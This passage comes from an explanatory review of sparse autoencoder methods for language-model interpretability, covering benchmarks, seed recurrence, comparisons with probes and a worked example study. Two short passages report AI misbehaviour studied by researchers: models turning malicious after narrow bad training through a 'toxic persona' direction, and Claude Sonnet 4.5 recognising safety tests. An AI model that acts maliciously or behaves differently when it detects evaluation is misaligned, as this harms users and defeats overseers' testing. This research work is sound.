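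Part of the disagreement between the two experiments disappears when we compare the same control. Fully frozen decoders did badly on both tests, and only the soft-frozen ones matched ordinary SAEs. The limit on the number of latents probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given feature has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09, so one latent can supply less than 1% of the feature's squared length. Many such latents together can supply much more. Korznikov and colleagues let a learned mask choose which latents to swap and report no limit on their number, so combinations of directions that each match a feature poorly could still score well on their test.

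Editing hundreds of latents can show that the dictionary preserves information about a concept, but not that any single latent represents it. A study that claims to have found one latent for a concept should therefore report how well editing that latent alone works.

### Tests with known answers

Some of the relevant features of a model trained on a board game are known. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used a model trained on the written moves of 16 million chess games. Its input doesn't include the board, but its next move is legal 99.8% of the time. The researchers listed 768 properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, and also listed board properties for an Othello model.

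The first score, coverage, averages the F1 scores of the best single latent for each property. The second, board reconstruction, measures how well the whole board can be predicted from all latents that correctly indicate a property at least 95% of the time when active.

| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
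| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random model scored far lower, so the SAEs found something that the trained model had learned. But few properties had a latent of their own. On a scale where the random model's score is 0% and the probe's is 100%, the chess SAE scored 43% on coverage and 87% on reconstruction. Most of the board could be read from the dictionary as a whole, often through latents for particular arrangements of pieces. A researcher who looked for a single "knight on f3" latent could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the knight.

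High scores also need a baseline for comparison, because some properties can be predicted without the computation being studied. Shi and colleagues note that in the same chess study, the reconstruction score was 0.52 at layer 1, where probes found little information about the board. Most of that score came from pieces that had not moved from their starting squares. When the researchers excluded those squares, the score fell to 0.01.

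*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculates such floors for probes. For Othello, it uses the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour, so only the score above this floor is evidence that the model computes the changes. For datasets of true and false statements, it measures how accurately a linear classifier can predict whether a statement is true from the wording alone. The accuracy was 0.46 for statements about cities but 0.99 for "larger than" comparisons. A probe or latent that scores 0.99 on those comparisons may be detecting only the wording.

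In synthetic data, researchers know every feature, but real features may be different. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and the correct L0 of 20. When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one of them found only three. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7–9%, mostly the common ones.

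TopK's success did not carry over to Gemma, where its restricted versions again scored close to the fully trained one, so these tests can't establish which design is best for a language model. They do show that explaining a large share of the variance, even at the correct width and L0, is not evidence that an autoencoder has learned the right latents.

### How reliable are the benchmark scores?

Small differences between dictionaries can also come from noise in the tests. Chanin (2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*) audited six tests in SAEBench, the benchmark that other researchers used to compare absorption at different widths. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed, and calculated the smallest difference between two single-run scores that would be unlikely to arise by chance.

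| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Detection with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Detection with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

By this standard, the 0.03 gap in detection between the fully trained and frozen-decoder dictionaries is too small to trust from single runs of the five-dataset test. But the difference between 0.87 and 0.90 in automated interpretability is large enough to be real.

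Chanin advises against using the last two tests in the table. Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on biased data, such as biographies in which every doctor is male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers ablate the latents most associated with gender. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether ablating the latents important to one classifier leaves other classifiers unaffected. With 500 ablated latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. Both tests involve interventions, so tests that appear causal need validation as much as any others.

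Results also vary between training runs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each, with a different seed each time. On several tests, a different variant scored best with each seed. The differences between variants clearly exceeded random variation on only seven of 34 scores, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. If a study trains each SAE only once, a small improvement may be due to chance.

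An average can also hide poor latents among the ones that matter most. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) ranks latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activity on a token. The ten most frequently active latents in an SAE typically account for 7.8% of this total.

Zhang and Wang also changed the interpretability test to catch latents with second meanings that their descriptions miss. Suppose a latent responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but its description mentions only Socrates. A random sample of texts will probably include neither, so the incomplete description predicts every case correctly. In their version, a language model uses the description to rank three texts, one each with low, medium and high activity, and would get the order right by guessing one time in six.

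Across more than 600 SAEs, accuracy was 61.8% for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. This difference is small, and two of the seven designs didn't show it. For TopK and BatchTopK, it was about five or six points. The dominant latents were also more likely to duplicate each other. In one SAE, a latent for "the" and a latent for words like "my" and "whose" were rarely active together but wrote similar directions, and adding either direction had similar effects on the model's output.

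Zhang and Wang describe the dominant latents as those that contribute most to the model's computation. But dominance measures a latent's activity in the dictionary, not its effect on the model, so researchers would still need ablations to find out which latents matter. Researchers who rely on a particular latent should also check its description, which may be poor even if the dictionary's descriptions are good on average.

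### Do the same latents come back?

An SAE's latents often don't reappear when someone retrains it from a different random seed, although we might expect them to if they represent features of the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared only about 30% of their latents. The small GPT-2 dictionaries mentioned earlier, with 3,072 latents each, shared 94%. The models, widths and matching rules all differ, so width alone may not explain the contrast.

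A latent that fails to reappear in a second training run could still represent a real feature. Suppose a layer has a million equally useful features and a dictionary has room for 100,000. If two training runs each learned a random 100,000 of those features, they would share only about 10% of their latents, even if every latent represented a real feature.

A latent that reappears with every seed may still not match a feature. Absorption lowers the loss, so many seeds may produce the same S latent with the same gaps. Recurrence does show that a latent isn't an accident of one run, so a study that relies on a single latent should test whether it recurs.

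### Known concepts and unexpected ones

Researchers often use SAEs to detect or change a concept they already have in mind, but several comparisons in 2025 found that simpler methods did this better. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on SAE latents with ordinary probes on 113 datasets, including cases with little data or unreliable labels, and found no consistent advantage for SAEs. Wu and colleagues found in *AxBench* that simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering, or pushing the model's activations in some direction to change its output.

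These results are not very surprising, because a probe is trained on labelled examples of the concept and can combine every dimension of the activation, while an SAE learns its latents without labels. Still, if a latent were exactly the model's own representation of a concept, it should be hard to beat as a detector. The comparisons therefore remove one argument that latents represent features, though they don't show that latents fail to do so.

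SAEs have been more useful when researchers didn't know what to look for. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers studied how training a model on bad data from a narrow area, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They compared the activity of SAE latents before and after this training. One latent stood out, and they linked it to a "toxic persona". Steering towards it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the retrained model.

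This is good evidence that the direction influences the behaviour. It doesn't show how the model computes the persona, or how the persona leads to particular answers.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a similar use, in which researchers take a conversation where a model behaved badly, look for active latents that might explain the behavior, and then use those latents to monitor other conversations or build attribution graphs. Finding the relevant latents can be difficult because even a short conversation can produce thousands of latent activations, many of them about syntax or particular words.

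As a possible solution, the researchers averaged the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation and trained an SAE on the averages, using the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B. When the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the most active latents in an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active latent in the averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. When a language model compared the two sets of latents as complete descriptions of a turn, it chose the averaged ones 77% of the time. However, the averaged latents were worse for picking out the right turn from ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for the ordinary ones. Averaging also discards which token a latent came from, so it is more useful for finding a hypothesis than for tracing a mechanism.

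### Google DeepMind changes priorities

Results like these contributed to the decision by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, announced in March 2025, to give SAE research a lower priority. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains why the team changed direction more broadly. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, at first trying to improve reconstruction and interpretability scores, and learned little about whether SAEs were useful. It learned more by testing them on practical tasks. SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but did worse than probes and steering vectors when the researchers already knew which concept they were interested in.

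Nanda's team now starts from a safety problem and chooses a task on a current model that can show whether a method helps. One example that influenced Nanda came from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become very good at recognising safety tests. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user. Subtracting this difference seemed to stop the model from treating the evaluation as a test, and the researchers didn't have to explain how it recognised tests.

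The change reflects a judgement about which methods are useful and is not evidence that SAE latents are wrong. Latents can still suggest hypotheses or help to monitor conversations. Those uses require good detection and testing on new cases, but not a full account of the mechanism.

### One study, step by step

In a hypothetical study, a researcher examines a 26-layer model using an SAE on the residual stream after layer 12. The SAE has 65,536 latents and an L0 of 60. One latent activates on sums with wrong answers, such as "17 + 25 = 43". The model often points out such mistakes, and the researcher wants to claim that the model detects arithmetic errors at layer 12 and uses this to correct the user.

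The six grades of claim that Shi and colleagues distinguish are a helpful guide here:

1. The activations contain some information about the property.
2. A stated kind of decoder can read it accurately.
3. The researcher has found the direction that represents it.
4. The dictionary's reconstruction can replace the activation without changing the model's behaviour.
5. Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed route.
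6. The account predicts the results of interventions that nobody used to build it.

A claim can meet a later grade without meeting an earlier one. For example, a reconstruction might preserve the model's behaviour even if none of the dictionary's directions is right.

**Comparing with a probe.** On new sums, half of them wrong, the latent is 80% accurate. A classifier that uses only surface properties of the text, such as the length of the numbers, reaches 55%, and a linear probe on the same activations reaches 95%. The latent closes $(80-55)/(95-55)$, or about 63%, of the gap between the text classifier and the probe. The probe's accuracy supports the claim that information about errors can be read from layer 12. If the text classifier had also reached 80%, the latent might have been responding only to surface properties.

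The researcher retrains the SAE with five seeds and finds a matching latent in four of the runs. With 16,384 latents, the matching latent also responds to spelling mistakes. With 262,144, it splits into separate latents for addition and subtraction. At a lower L0, the latent misses many errors. The researcher can therefore make a claim about a direction that SAEs often find at this layer, but can't claim that "arithmetic error" is a single unit in the model. If the latent had appeared with only one seed, the claim would have to be about that dictionary, though the latent could still be a useful detector.

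SAEs on the MLP outputs have a similar latent at layers 8 and 9, and one appears in the residual stream from layer 9 onwards. So the model does not detect the error at layer 12, which is just where the researcher happened to look. To find out how the two MLPs are related, the researcher removes layer 8's contribution inside the model. If layer 9 still writes its part, the layers produce the feature jointly. If layer 9 writes nothing, it was amplifying what layer 8 wrote or computing something from it. Neither outcome explains how attention heads brought the numbers together.

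The model normally corrects 70% of the wrong sums. Setting the latent to zero, while keeping the rest of the activation and the SAE's error, lowers this to 45%. Ablating other latents of similar strength on the same tokens lowers it only to 69%, and removing the probe's direction lowers it to 30%. The model evidently uses something along the latent's direction, though the probe's direction captures more of what it uses. If ablating a latent from a frozen-decoder SAE had lowered the rate as much, the result would be weak evidence about this particular direction.

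**Measuring the error term.** The researcher pairs each wrong sum with a correct one and swaps their activations at layer 12. The results are:

| Part swapped | Corrections of wrong sums | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | – |
| The whole activation | 10% | 100% |
| All the SAE's latents | 34% | 60% |
| Only the SAE's error | 52% | 30% |

The dictionary alone carries a little over half of the layer's effect, and almost a third can pass through a part that no latent describes. These two effects don't have to add up to 100%, because later layers can respond to combinations of the two parts. The researcher can't claim that the latents fully account for the behaviour, even at this one layer.

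So far, the researcher can solidly claim that the model represents arithmetic errors, that MLPs in layers 8 and 9 contribute to this, and that the model uses the information when it corrects people. To claim a mechanism, the researcher must also explain how the model compares the stated answer with the correct one. That explanation must predict, for example, which attention heads the researcher can block to make the model miss errors in addition but not in subtraction. If such predictions hold on new sums, they support the steps in the explanation for sums of that kind. If they fail, the latent is still a readable and useful sign of an arithmetic error, but the study hasn't found how the model detects one.
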